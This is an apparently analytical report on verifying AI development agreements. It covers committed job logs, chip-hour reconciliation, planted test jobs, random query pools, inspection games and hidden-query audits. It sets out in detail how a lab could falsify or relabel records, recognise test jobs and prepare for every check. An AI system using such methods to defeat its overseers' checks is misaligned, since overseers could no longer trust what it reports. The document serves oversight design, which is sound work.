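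Restrictions on moving weapons away from the base took effect before the inspectors named the missile they would inspect. The treaty text in *New START annex inspections* refers to missiles located at the site "at the time pre-inspection restrictions were implemented". The host knew that inspectors were coming to count warheads, but it didn't know which missile they would choose and could no longer move an overloaded one off the base.

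The treaty also helped each side track weapons between visits. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that missiles carried unique identifiers, and that Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before any missile left its production plant so that American satellites and other sensors could watch.

None of this could force a country to admit inspectors. The United States and Russia paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and later argued about whether Russian inspectors were able to travel to the United States, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. An inspector who returns after three years can't find out how many warheads a missile carried during the break, but could still check a three-year-old job log against its root hash if the lab had kept the log.

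### Olympic samples and tests from the future

Once evidence is fixed, inspectors can apply checks that did not exist when the host produced it. Olympic authorities have done this with stored doping samples.

The largest programme covered the 2012 Games in London. According to the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022), laboratories re-analysed 2,727 samples and found 73 violations. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46. Most cases involved anabolic steroids, which laboratories detected from long-term traces in the body with a method that did not exist in 2012.

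The International Olympic Committee (IOC) conducted 4,800 tests for the 2008 Beijing Games and later selected 1,053 samples for re-analysis, according to German Sport University Cologne's *IOC - Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012*. The IOC's *IOC reanalysis programme Beijing 2008 and London 2012 (Update)* (2017) records 65 resulting cases, 5 from a round in 2009 and 60 from rounds in 2016. These counts don't show how common doping was, because the authorities picked samples partly by risk. The London programme, for instance, drew on investigations into organised cheating in Russia.

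The London laboratories used new tests but looked only for substances that were already banned in 2012. An AI agreement could likewise let inspectors run new scripts on old records but judge the results by the rules in force when the records were made. An honest lab then need not fear that a later rule would turn permitted work into a breach.

Re-analysis should work better on captured network traffic than on job logs. A lab writes its own job log, so a new script may find nothing if someone falsified the log at the outset. Captured traffic is closer to a urine sample, in which the athlete's body produces the evidence.

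Late detection is also less useful for AI than for sport. The IOC can take back a medal eight years later, but a lab caught after a forbidden training run keeps what it learned. Cankaya notes that punishment has to come in time to deter cheating. Late detection also requires evidence that lasts. Samples from Beijing and London could be re-tested for only eight years, a limit that has since risen to ten, and an AI agreement would similarly have to specify how long labs must keep their records.

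### False and missing records

A commitment preserves a false record just as well as a true one. If the lab's software enters an engineer's name when an agent launches a job, the false name goes into that night's root and will pass every later check against it. Hashing its ledgers every evening would not have stopped HealthSouth from reporting billions in invented earnings.

The commitment makes lying harder because the lab has to lie before it knows which scripts will run. If it also commits to its transcripts and login records, it can't adjust them later to match a false entry. Record shaping therefore takes more work and is less likely to succeed. The size of both effects depends on how well the lab can predict the inspector's questions.

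| What the host does | Does the commitment expose it? | What else could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits or deletes a record after reading the script | Yes | A copy held elsewhere |
| Enters a false name when the job starts | No | Transcripts, login records, captured traffic |
| Logs a training job as an evaluation | No | Rerunning the job |
| Never logs the job | No | Chip-hour totals, captured traffic |
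| Runs the job in a data centre the inspectors don't know about | No | Whistleblowers, intelligence |

Nuclear inspectors know the problem of missing records well. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2006 that the IAEA was visiting some enrichment plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year but could not detect undeclared production of low-enriched uranium. Every cylinder in the operator's declarations could be present and correct while undeclared cylinders passed through the same machines.

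They proposed comparing the mailbox with cameras watching the points where cylinders connect to the plant. Inspectors would arrive at random times, and the cameras would show whether the operator had hurriedly disconnected a cylinder in the meantime. In their example, an operator who secretly devotes a fifth of the plant's capacity to undeclared work needs 19 days to produce a significant amount. Thirteen random visits a year would give the inspectors about an even chance of arriving on one of those days. They would need fewer visits if the operator cheated more slowly, because the undeclared cylinders would be connected for longer.

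### Reconciling chip-hours

The cameras help because the operator doesn't produce their recordings. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes how the IAEA applies the same principle across its work. The agency compares states' reports with its own inspectors' measurements and with other information, such as news reports and scientific papers. Each facility also provides an itemised list of its nuclear material, which the agency uses to calculate whether any is missing. Krawec suggests an equivalent list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre, but rates its feasibility as low for now because it would require an authority with the power to demand the information.

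If inspectors had such a list, they could check whether the job log accounts for all the time the chips were available. Suppose they have counted 10,000 chips. Over a 30-day month, or 720 hours, those chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. The jobs in the committed log add up to 6.84 million, which leaves a gap of 5%, or 360,000 chip-hours. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, or about 40% of the peak rate of an H100, the missing time is enough for

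360,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 5 × 10^23 operations.

That is a great deal of research. Scher cites an estimate by Barnett (2025) that about half of the innovations took less than roughly 10^21 operations each. The gap is about 500 times that amount.

The inspector would have to account for all but about 700 chip-hours, or 0.01% of the month's total, to rule out even one hidden project of that size. The whole data centre provides that much in just over four minutes. Broken chips, maintenance and restarted jobs would surely leave a larger gap even at an honest lab. Reconciling chip-hours can therefore expose a large secret training run, but it can't show that a lab has stopped doing small experiments.

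Small experiments may not be enough for a cheating lab, though. Scher notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, and that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale. To learn whether a forbidden method works at a larger scale, a lab may eventually have to run it on enough chips to leave a visible gap.

Inspectors could narrow the gap by requiring the lab to log idle time as well and testing some of those entries. They could fill the memory of a supposedly idle machine with random data, then demand randomly chosen pieces of it back within a strict time limit. A machine that returns them has no room left for a secret job. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and filling their disks would take hours, so inspectors could do this only occasionally. They would also have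 to make sure the machine wasn't fetching the data from a neighbour, and Cankaya knows of no demonstration that timing over a network can tell local data from fetched data.

Even if the logged chip-hours add up exactly, the labels may be wrong, because a forbidden training job uses the same number of chip-hours when the host logs it as an evaluation. The inspector would have to rerun the job or examine the captured traffic to catch the false label.

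### Planting test jobs

An inspector can also test whether the lab logs its activity honestly by creating canaries, which are events that should appear in the log and whose true details the inspector already knows. Suppose the agreement lets the inspector start 20 jobs a quarter through the lab's normal systems, without telling the people who keep the records. Once the lab has committed to its log, the inspector looks for the 20 jobs. The log is incomplete if any are missing and inaccurate if any have the wrong size or launcher.

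Ordinary test jobs would catch careless logging, but a cheating lab would have no reason to hide them. Some test jobs therefore have to look like violations. For example, the inspector could have an agent start a large training job without sign-off and stop it after a few minutes. If the log later shows an engineer's name in the sign-off field, the inspector has reason to suspect the lab falsified the entry, because no engineer approved that job.

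The method fails if the lab can recognise the test jobs. It could then log those correctly and falsify the rest, much as Volkswagen's software ran the full pollution controls only during a test. To avoid this, the test jobs would have to come from ordinary accounts and resemble the lab's own research, so a few employees would probably have to help the inspector without telling their employer. The idea is untested on AI labs. The nearest item in Scher's catalogue is the sting operation, in which investigators pose as customers or recruiters for a covert project. A lab might well object to a sting run on its own chips.

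## Drawing queries at random from an agreed list

A host that has already read a script can write false records to suit it, and fixing the records in advance can't prevent that. A query pool is meant to make this preparation too much work, because the host has read and accepted every script on the list but doesn't know which ones it will face. After the host commits to its records, a few scripts are drawn at random, and only those run.

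A random draw also protects the inspector, who might reveal a suspicion or an informant by choosing the script.

The host's review is hard because two counts that are harmless separately can together expose a secret. A pool of 100 scripts contains 4,950 pairs and about 17 trillion possible sets of ten, far too many to check by hand. The parties can avoid this problem by allowing only pass/fail answers, since ten such answers carry at most ten bits, whichever scripts are drawn.

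### Sampling records

A draw can select records, scripts or both. The four-condition script reads all 200,000 job records in seconds, so the inspector gains nothing by running it on a sample. Sampling records makes sense when each check takes substantial work, such as rerunning a job or having a person compare a sign-off with the agent's transcript.

If a share f of the records is bad and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of drawing at least one bad record is

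1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are bad, as in the running example, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad record. The same sample size would be enough for a log a thousand times longer, provided 1% of its records were bad. But the required sample grows quickly as violations become rarer.

| Bad records among 200,000 | Records to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
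| 2,000 | 299 |
| 200 | about 3,000 |
| 20 | about 28,000 |
| 1 | 190,000 |

The formula assumes the inspector can draw the same record twice. This makes little difference for small samples, but for 20 bad records the formula gives a sample size of about 30,000. The table instead shows the lower figure for a sample without repeats.

The inspector also has to recognise a bad record. If the check catches one only half the time, the sample for the first row doubles to 598. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example in which an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those examined. The chance of catching a particular faulty control is 32% in one audit and about 69% over three. The book recommends improving the detection rate or choosing the controls better instead of hiring more auditors.

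Sampling has worked roughly as the formula predicts in small experiments on training runs. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, had the person training a model save checkpoints, snapshots from which training can resume. A verifier then reran 10 short segments, drawn at random, and checked whether each result matched the saved record. If someone had fabricated 10% of the run, the formula gives a 35% chance that all ten draws would miss the fabricated part. In the experiments, 31% to 49% of such runs passed, depending on the type of model. With 30% fabricated, 2% to 4% passed. The verifier would need to rerun 29 segments to catch at least 95% of runs with 10% fabricated.

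Statistical detectors that looked only at the trainer's reported figures needed less computation, but did little better than chance at telling fabricated runs from honest ones. However, the tests used models with at most 500,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and the fabrication was simple. Other researchers have forged logs that pass this kind of check using less computation than honest training. A single altered segment would also usually go undetected, since the chance of drawing it was between 1.5% and 12%.

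Rerunning a sample of jobs can also support the chip-hour accounts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests combining these reruns with other evidence until the remaining unverified chip time is too short for a violation. Cankaya adds that the inspector should not give the host's claimed result to the machine doing the rerun, because a compromised machine could return that result without computing anything.

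### Sampling queries

When a script can read every record, the inspector should randomise the choice of script. Suppose the pool contains 100 scripts, the host has shaped its records to pass 90 of them, and the inspector runs ten drawn at random. The chance that all ten are among the 90 is

(90/100) × (89/99) × … × (81/91) ≈ 33%.

So the chance that at least one unprepared script runs is about 67%. If the inspector always ran the same ten known scripts, the host could prepare for all ten and never face an unprepared one.

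| Scripts the host has prepared for, out of 100 | Chance that ten random scripts include an unprepared one |
|---|---|
| 50 | 99.9% |
| 80 | 90% |
| 90 | 67% |
| 95 | 42% |
| 99 | 10% |
| 100 | 0% |

These figures are the chances of detection only if every unprepared script exposes the violation, which is a strong assumption. For example, a script that checks login times may find nothing wrong with a job whose size the host has falsified. If each unprepared script independently exposed the violation only half the time, the 67% chance of detection would fall to about 41%.

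If answers had no downside, the inspector should run all 100 scripts, because running fewer can only lower the chance of detection. The main reasons to run fewer are leakage and false alarms. A hundred pass/fail answers can leak up to 100 bits of information. If each script wrongly fails an honest host 1% of the time, independently, about 63% of inspections using all 100 scripts will produce at least one false alarm, compared with about 10% of inspections using ten. Combining all 100 results into one verdict would reduce the leakage but not the false alarms.

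### A draw that neither side can steer

An inspector who controlled the draw could pick the scripts most useful for espionage, and a host that controlled it could pick the ones it had prepared for. The two sides can avoid this by producing the random number together:

1. Each side secretly picks a random number from 0 to 99, adds a long random string so that nobody can guess it, and sends the other a hash of both.
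2. Once both hashes have arrived, each side reveals its number and string.
3. Each side checks the other's number against its hash.
4. They add the two numbers and keep the last two digits. If the host picked 37 and the inspector 85, the sum is 122 and script 22 runs.

In practice, they would use much longer numbers and feed the result into a public procedure that selects all ten scripts at once. The result is random as long as at least one side picks its number at random and keeps it hidden until both have committed, so neither side has to trust the other's number.

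The weak point is the second step, because the side that reveals last can work out the result first and refuse to reveal its number if it dislikes that result. Lee and Gee (2025) call this a last-revealer attack in *Commit-Reveal²*. If the host has prepared for 90 scripts and a refusal leads to a new draw, one refusal cuts the chance of running an unprepared script from 67% to 45%, and a second cuts it to 30%.

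Designers of blockchain systems have tried several remedies for the same attack. Lee and Gee randomise the order in which people reveal their numbers. Ferreira et al. (2026), in *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems*, mix in a public value that does not exist until later. If everyone has to reveal their numbers before then, nobody can know the result when deciding whether to refuse. *RANDAO-based RNG* (2024) proposes secret sharing, which splits a number among several parties so that enough of them together can rebuild it. *RANDGENER* (2023) uses a slow computation to recover a withheld number, and adds a penalty.

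Parties to a treaty have a simpler option, because the treaty can specify what happens if either side refuses to reveal its number. For example, it could require the host always to reveal first. If the host refused, the inspector's number alone would decide the draw, so the host would lose its influence without having learned the result. If the inspector then refused, the inspection would be cancelled but still count towards the year's total. The inspector could therefore cancel an unwelcome draw but not replace it with another.

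### Publishing the odds

Mathematicians have studied inspections as games since the early 1960s. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, analysed an inspector who may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. Dresher assumed that the inspected side may tamper with whatever the inspector samples from.

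The basic condition for deterrence is the earlier formula for record shaping, turned round to give the chance of detection, q. B is again what the host gains from undetected cheating and L what it loses if the inspector catches it. If preparing the records costs nothing, the host does better to comply when

q > B / (B + L).

Avenhaus (2004) derives the same condition in *Applications of Inspection Games*, using different notation. With B = 100 and L = 300, the chance of detection must exceed 25% to deter cheating. In the pool of 100, a host that has prepared for 97 scripts still faces a 27% chance that inspectors will draw one it hasn't prepared for, so cheating is worthwhile only if it has prepared for at least 98. If the penalty is only 20, the threshold rises to 83%, and preparing for 85 scripts is enough.

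The inspector can publish q. A host that knows detection is 30% likely also knows that cheating isn't worthwhile. But the host must not know the outcome of the draw in advance, because it could then cheat whenever it was safe.

Avenhaus gives an example from Munich's public transport. If the only penalty for travelling without a ticket is a fine, inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine. With a hypothetical fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that is 5%. Munich's actual figures roughly fitted this rule, so according to the model the fines should have covered the cost of the checks. But in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus attributes this partly to habitual fare dodgers, who often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets, so the checks were not purely random. The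 city could safely have announced how often it checked tickets, but it needed inspectors that passengers couldn't recognise.

### Why the inspector gains by committing to the odds

An inspector who makes no binding promise to inspect has a credibility problem. If the host always complies, inspections find nothing, so the inspector is tempted to save the money, and the host can then cheat. In equilibrium, each side is indifferent between its two options. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1, catching a violation is worth 20, and an inspection always detects a violation. The host then cheats 5% of the time, which makes the expected benefit of an inspection equal to its cost. The inspector inspects 25% of the time, the rate at which the host expects to do equally well by cheating or complying.

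Raising the penalty from 300 to 900 does not reduce cheating. The inspector then needs to inspect only 10% of the time to keep the host indifferent between cheating and complying, and the host still cheats 5% of the time. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". The paradox disappears if the inspector can commit to an inspection rate. At the original penalty, committing to inspect slightly more than 25% of the time makes compliance the host's best choice every time.

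Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, pointed out that only the inspector can make this kind of announcement, because the host has already promised to comply and can't openly threaten to break that promise. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, also conclude that the inspector is naturally suited to the role of leader, the player who announces a strategy and is bound by it.

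Conitzer (2016), *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, uses a small game to show how much a leader can gain by committing to a random choice. The leader chooses up or down, and the follower chooses left or right. The follower wants to answer up with left and down with right. The leader does better with up whatever the follower does, but wants the follower to choose right. If they choose at the same time, the result is up and left, which gives the leader 1. If the leader commits to down in advance, the follower chooses right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to down 51% of the time and up 49% of the time, right is still the follower's best reply, and the leader gets 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49 on average.

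In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is always the other's loss, the leader neither gains nor loses by committing. The best odds may also be the same whether or not the leader commits, as *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) shows for a class of games about guarding targets. In such a game, an inspector could choose the odds without knowing whether the host believed the announcement.

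The host still needs a reason to believe that the inspector will follow the published procedure. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the usual argument that a defender who repeatedly plays the same odds where others can watch gains a reputation for doing so. A joint draw provides stronger evidence from the first day, because the host takes part and can see that the inspector is following the procedure.

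The inspector should set the odds comfortably above the threshold. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) proves that in almost all games of this kind, the leader's ideal commitment is either not random at all or unstable. In an inspection, the lowest rate that deters cheating leaves the host indifferent, so a small misjudgement can lead it to cheat. If the host's gain is 150 rather than the assumed 100, the threshold is 33%, and a published rate of 26% would not deter it.

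Deterrence is also a weaker goal than detection. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two rival countries. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other doesn't answer in time, and 1 if the other finds out and both start racing. A country therefore gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to deter it. But a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time, and reducing that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

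Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, but the gap between 32% and 90% matters for any agreement that a single violation could defeat. In the same example, the monitoring needed for deterrence roughly doubles over the first two years of the pause, so a rate that deters at the start may be too low later. More monitoring is needed because computing capacity keeps growing, so a secret project could catch up faster and leave the other side less time to respond.

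### When the inspections run out

If the number of inspections is fixed, the host can cheat without risk once the inspector has used them up. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a general version of Dresher's game in which the host can count the inspector's visits. Suppose there is one inspection in three months, and the host loses as much by being caught as it would gain from a successful violation. The inspector's best schedule is a 25% chance of coming in the first month, 25% in the second and 50% in the third. Half the time, the inspection comes before the last month, and the host then has at least one month to cheat without risk. Even if the inspector publishes and follows the best odds, the host complies only while an inspection remains.

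Nguyen and colleagues found the same weakness in their own design. If the trainer sees the draws as training proceeds, it knows after the tenth that no more checks will follow and can safely fabricate the rest of the run. They suggest giving every segment its own independent chance of a check. The parties to an inspection agreement could likewise hold a weekly draw to decide whether an inspection takes place. They would know the average number of inspections in a year but not whether any given inspection was the last. Von Stengel suggests, as a possible extension of the model, writing such a frequency into the treaty and using a public device to make the draw.

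### How a host can beat the pool

No draw can find a violation that every script in the pool would miss. If all 100 scripts read only the job log and the transcripts, none will find work in an undeclared data centre. The host's right to reject scripts can create such blind spots. Suppose the host can prepare for 90 scripts but not for the other ten. If it rejects those ten for leaking too much, the chance that an unprepared script runs falls from 67% to zero. The agreement should therefore settle the grounds for rejection in advance and require a substitute for each rejected script that examines the same conduct but reveals less.

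Similar scripts make a pool look larger than it is. Suppose the 100 scripts fall into ten groups of ten, and the scripts in each group test the same evidence with slightly different wording. False records that pass one script in a group will pass the other nine, so the host needs only ten sets of false records to prepare for the whole pool. An inspector that knows the groups can draw one script from each instead of ten from the whole pool. A host that has prepared for only nine groups will then always face a script it hasn't prepared for. Avenhaus notes that inspectors who divide their work into groups like this should put more effort into those where cheating is most profitable.

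Repeated inspections help the inspector at first. A host that has prepared for 90 scripts, and changes nothing, has about a 99% chance of facing one it has not prepared for within four quarterly draws. This holds only if the inspector draws from the full pool every time. If the inspector never repeated a script, the host would know the last ten in advance. But the host can use the year to prepare for the remaining scripts, and it learns from every pass that its false records survived the scripts drawn. To counter this, the parties could replace some of the pool each year. The host would still review the new scripts for leakage, but would have to prepare for them from scratch.

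A host may also gain more by preparing for every script. With B = 100 and L = 300, a host that has prepared for 98 scripts expects to gain about 24 from cheating, before the cost of preparation. Preparing for the ninety-ninth script raises this to 60, and preparing for the last one raises it to 100. Because the last few scripts add the most, a host that has prepared for the rest has good reason to finish. In this example, the pool deters cheating only if preparing for all 100 scripts costs more than 100. At 1.5 per script, a cheating host would lose money. If AI agents cut the cost to 0.5, the host would keep half of its gain and face no risk from the pool.

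A host that prepares for the whole pool by changing its conduct is really complying. Suppose the scripts compare sign-offs with transcripts, login records, messages and network measurements. At perhaps ten minutes per job, genuine human decisions for the 2,000 violations in the running example would take about 333 hours a quarter. If forging consistent evidence across all those systems would cost more than honest review and the work the host would have to give up, its cheapest way to pass is to let its engineers decide. A host that does so for every job the rule covers has complied, even if its only motive was to pass. If it obtains real decisions only for the jobs the scripts can check, its compliance is narrow.

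Before relying on a pool, the parties could estimate which of these takes the least work. They could give an independent team a test log full of violations and access to the best available AI agents, then measure how much work the team needs to get the log past all 100 scripts.

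## Hiding the queries from the host

A host that has read every script in a pool can prepare for all of them if it has enough AI labour. The inspector can make this harder by hiding which scripts ran, even after the inspection, or by hiding the text of the scripts.

In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) gives two reasons why an inspector may need secret tests. A test can contain dangerous knowledge, for example if it measures how much an AI model knows about biological weapons. And a host that knows a test in detail can "teach to the test", passing it while defeating its purpose. Harack's answer is mutual privacy, in which a computation uses both sides' secrets without revealing either side's secrets to the other.

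Hiding the script from the host lets the inspector use it again on next quarter's records and keeps the host from learning what the inspector suspects. It does not improve the current check once the host has committed to its records.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) defines a mutual privacy problem as one where each side needs information that the other wants to keep private. The lab and the inspector have this problem. The paper covers outside evaluators who test AI models, and finds that existing methods rarely consider the evaluators' privacy. Evaluators sometimes protect their tests by withholding them. For example, evaluators tested OpenAI's o3 model on only the "semi-private" questions in the ARC-AGI benchmark, because using the fully private ones would have exposed them to OpenAI.

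### Retrieving an answer without revealing the question

Private information retrieval is a cryptographic method for looking up one entry in someone else's database without revealing which entry it was. Suppose a host holds five yes-or-no answers, written as 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the inspector wants the fourth:

1. The inspector encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends them to the host. The encryption is randomised, so the host can't tell which of the five is the 1.
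2. The host multiplies each encrypted number by its own answer in the same position and adds the results. It can do this without decrypting anything, because the inspector has used homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers.
3. The host returns the total, still encrypted. The inspector decrypts it and gets 1, the fourth answer.

The host has to include every answer in the calculation, since skipping one would show that the inspector had not asked for it. This used to make the method slow, but recent versions do most of the computation in advance.

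### An audit with hidden questions

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) presents R2esPIR, an audit built on this method. One of the paper's motivating examples is Meta's clean-up of the ads that Japanese regulators were searching for. In the paper's setting, an auditor checks whether a company's prediction model treats two groups of people equally, and the company wants to pass by giving the auditor false answers without changing the model.

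The audit works as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a large candidate set of cases.
2. The company runs its model on all of them and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a commitment to these answers.
3. The auditor picks a random sample of the cases and looks up their answers by private information retrieval. The company doesn't learn which cases are in the sample.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the two groups, meaning the difference in the share of people who get a positive prediction. The company passes if the gap is no larger than an agreed tolerance, ε.

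The auditor also includes a few canaries, which are queries whose true answers it already knows. It may have obtained these answers by using the company's public service like any other customer. If the company answers a canary falsely, the auditor can detect it.

The lookups take little time and bandwidth. With a database of 128 kibibytes, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, one lookup took around a millisecond and used 8 kibibytes of traffic. With a database of 8 gibibytes, it took 3.6 seconds and used 2.4 mebibytes.

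Godinot and colleagues' claim that the auditor learns only the answers in its sample seems too strong for the version they describe. The company stores its answers in a grid, and its encrypted reply covers a whole column, so the auditor could decrypt every answer in that column. Ordinary private information retrieval protects only the question, but other versions also protect the database, and a lab worried about leakage should insist on one of those.

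### How few false answers it takes

If the company knows the auditor's sample, it needs very few false answers. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by at most 1/n_min, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample. If the true gap is d, Proposition 1 in the paper therefore says that the company has to change at least

(|d| − ε) × n_min

answers, rounded up. Take a sample of 400 people, with 200 in each group, and a gap that is 0.01 above the tolerance. Each false answer closes the gap by 0.005, so two are enough.

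The chance that canaries expose the company is

1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k,

where m is the number of changed answers, n the size of the sample, k the number of canaries, and q the chance that the company fails to recognise a canary. With two changes among 400 answers, 50 canaries and q = 0.8, the chance is about 18%. With five canaries it is about 2%.

The formula assumes that the company's changes are as likely to affect a canary as any other case, which would not be true of ordinary test jobs in a job log.

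### Does hiding the questions double detection?

Godinot and colleagues compared the two kinds of audit on three datasets, with a company that wanted to hide half of its gap and a candidate set twice as large as the sample. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, divided here by race, the chance of detection with 50 canaries rose from 67.9% to 90.0% when the questions were hidden. On HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts divided by language, it rose from 1.5% to 2.8%. HateDay's gap was tiny and its smaller group made up only 8% of the posts, so a few changes were enough to hide the gap in either audit.

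Detection roughly doubled in most of the comparisons where it was not already high. But the proof does not show that the company has to make as many changes as these results assume. Theorem 1 gives the number of changes in the candidate set as

(|d| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)) × N_min,

where N_min is the size of the smaller group in the candidate set. A company that makes this many changes passes with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The square root is a safety margin, because the gap in a random sample can be larger than the gap in the whole candidate set. The theorem says that this many changes *suffice*. It doesn't say that fewer would fail, and the margin comes from a cautious bound, so fewer often will succeed. The paper nevertheless describes the result as showing how many answers a cheating company must falsify.

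In the experiments, the margin was too large to use. For COMPAS by race, the gap was 0.164 and the tolerance 0.082, but the margin for an 80% chance of passing was about 0.113, so the company would have had to bring its gap below zero. Godinot and colleagues instead assumed that it would remove the gap completely, which takes 156 changes. They say this problem arose in some of their cases, but from the figures they report, it arose in all seven. The doubling therefore compares a company that knows the questions and removes half its gap with one that doesn't know them and removes the whole gap.

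A company could change fewer answers. For COMPAS by race, 78 changes would bring the gap in the candidate set down to the tolerance. That is 2.8% of the 2,778 answers, the same share as the 39 changes among 1,389 in the ordinary audit, so canaries would be no more likely to expose the changes. But the company would pass only about half the time, depending on the sample.

The table compares the options when there are 50 canaries. The chances of passing a hidden audit are estimates that assume about half of each group gets a positive prediction and that the gap in the sample is normally distributed. The last column is the chance that the company passes and no canary exposes it.

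| Audit | Answers changed | Chance of passing | Chance that canaries expose it | Chance of getting away with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions known | 39 of 1,389 | 100% | 68% | 32% |
| Questions hidden | 78 of 2,778 | about 50% | 68% | about 16% |
| Questions hidden | 94 of 2,778 | about 80% | 75% | about 20% |
| Questions hidden | 156 of 2,778 | nearly 100% | 90% | about 10% |

On these estimates, hiding the questions lowers the company's best chance of escaping detection from 32% to about 20%, a smaller improvement than the published comparison suggests. The improvement would shrink with a larger sample, because luck would matter less and the company could leave a smaller margin. Doubling the candidate set doubles the number of changes but leaves the share of false answers the same, and canaries respond to that share.

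### Hidden draws from a query pool

The same method could hide an inspector's choice from a query pool. The sealed environment would run all 300 accepted scripts on the committed records and store the answers, and the inspector would privately retrieve ten of them. The host would not learn which scripts the inspector chose or which of its false records had gone undetected, as it would after an ordinary draw. The inspector could also choose scripts based on a suspicion, or use the same one every quarter, without revealing this to the host.

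The host could still prepare for the whole pool. Godinot and colleagues recognise the same limit in their audit, where the company knows the full candidate set. They mention a stronger design with no shared list, in which the company runs its model on encrypted questions, but they consider it too slow and restrictive for most uses today. The host might also object to a choice of queries it can't see, unless the sealed environment chooses them at random.

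### What the inspector knows and the host doesn't

Hiding the queries helps most when the inspector has an independent way to tell true answers from false ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies an auditor who knows roughly what honest answers should look like. It proves that this knowledge is useless if the company has it too, because the company can then look for answers that are both fair and believable, and will pass as long as some exist. An auditor who relies on a public dataset is in this position.

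A private dataset works better, though not well. The auditor collects cases with known correct labels, asks the company's model about them, and becomes suspicious if too many answers are wrong. In experiments with US employment data and photographs of celebrities, a company could often hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When the number of questions rose from 100 to 5,000, the gap the company could hide fell towards zero in one of the four settings shown, which was predicting whether a person in a photograph was smiling. In the other three, the company could still hide some of the gap.

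Smiling is easy to recognise, so honest models rarely get it wrong and false answers stand out. On harder tasks, honest models made mistakes roughly 10% to 20% of the time, and a cheating company could hide its false answers among those mistakes. An inspector's private evidence about a job log would have the same limitation. If a network device recorded thousands of busy chips during six hours when the log shows none, a single comparison would reveal the discrepancy. But if an honest lab's job labels disagree with the network measurements one time in ten, the inspector will struggle to notice a few relabelled training jobs, even if the measurements are secret.

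An inspector who chooses secret questions cleverly may do no better than one who picks them at random. Earlier work on manipulation-proof auditing considers a company that answers truthfully during the audit and switches to a different model afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers to the audit questions, since the auditor could ask them again. In *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) proved that if the company's models are flexible enough to fit any data, no way of choosing questions beats random sampling. With such models, the answer to one question gives no information about the answers to the others. An auditor who has checked 10% of each group can therefore only narrow the gap between groups to a range 1.8 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. In tests on three datasets, the more flexible models were harder to audit.

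A job log gives a host as much flexibility as possible, because the host can write each entry separately. An inspector with no outside evidence should therefore sample records at random. Keeping a clever selection secret shouldn't be expected to add much, because the host's commitment to the log already prevents it from switching records later.

### Secret tests on secret models

AI evaluators have begun to use secure enclaves to give both sides privacy. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory is encrypted by the chip, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the running software. Outsiders can check this signed statement, called an attestation, before they send any data.

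OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI). According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its private models, and AISI supplied five rows of a biology dataset as a stand-in for a confidential test. Each side could write and test code using an invented mock-up of the other's material, but could not see the material itself. Both sides read and signed all the code before it ran. Only the researcher who started the evaluation received the result, and the enclave shut down afterwards.

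The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and writing the code and getting both sides to approve it took the rest.

Harack cites this pilot as evidence that mutual privacy is already possible and writes that the approach could be used at scale today. But Anthropic read and signed the evaluation code, so in this report's terms the pilot was a disclosed query on hidden test questions. The model's structure was also visible. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 pilot used public material and did not protect anyone's real secrets.

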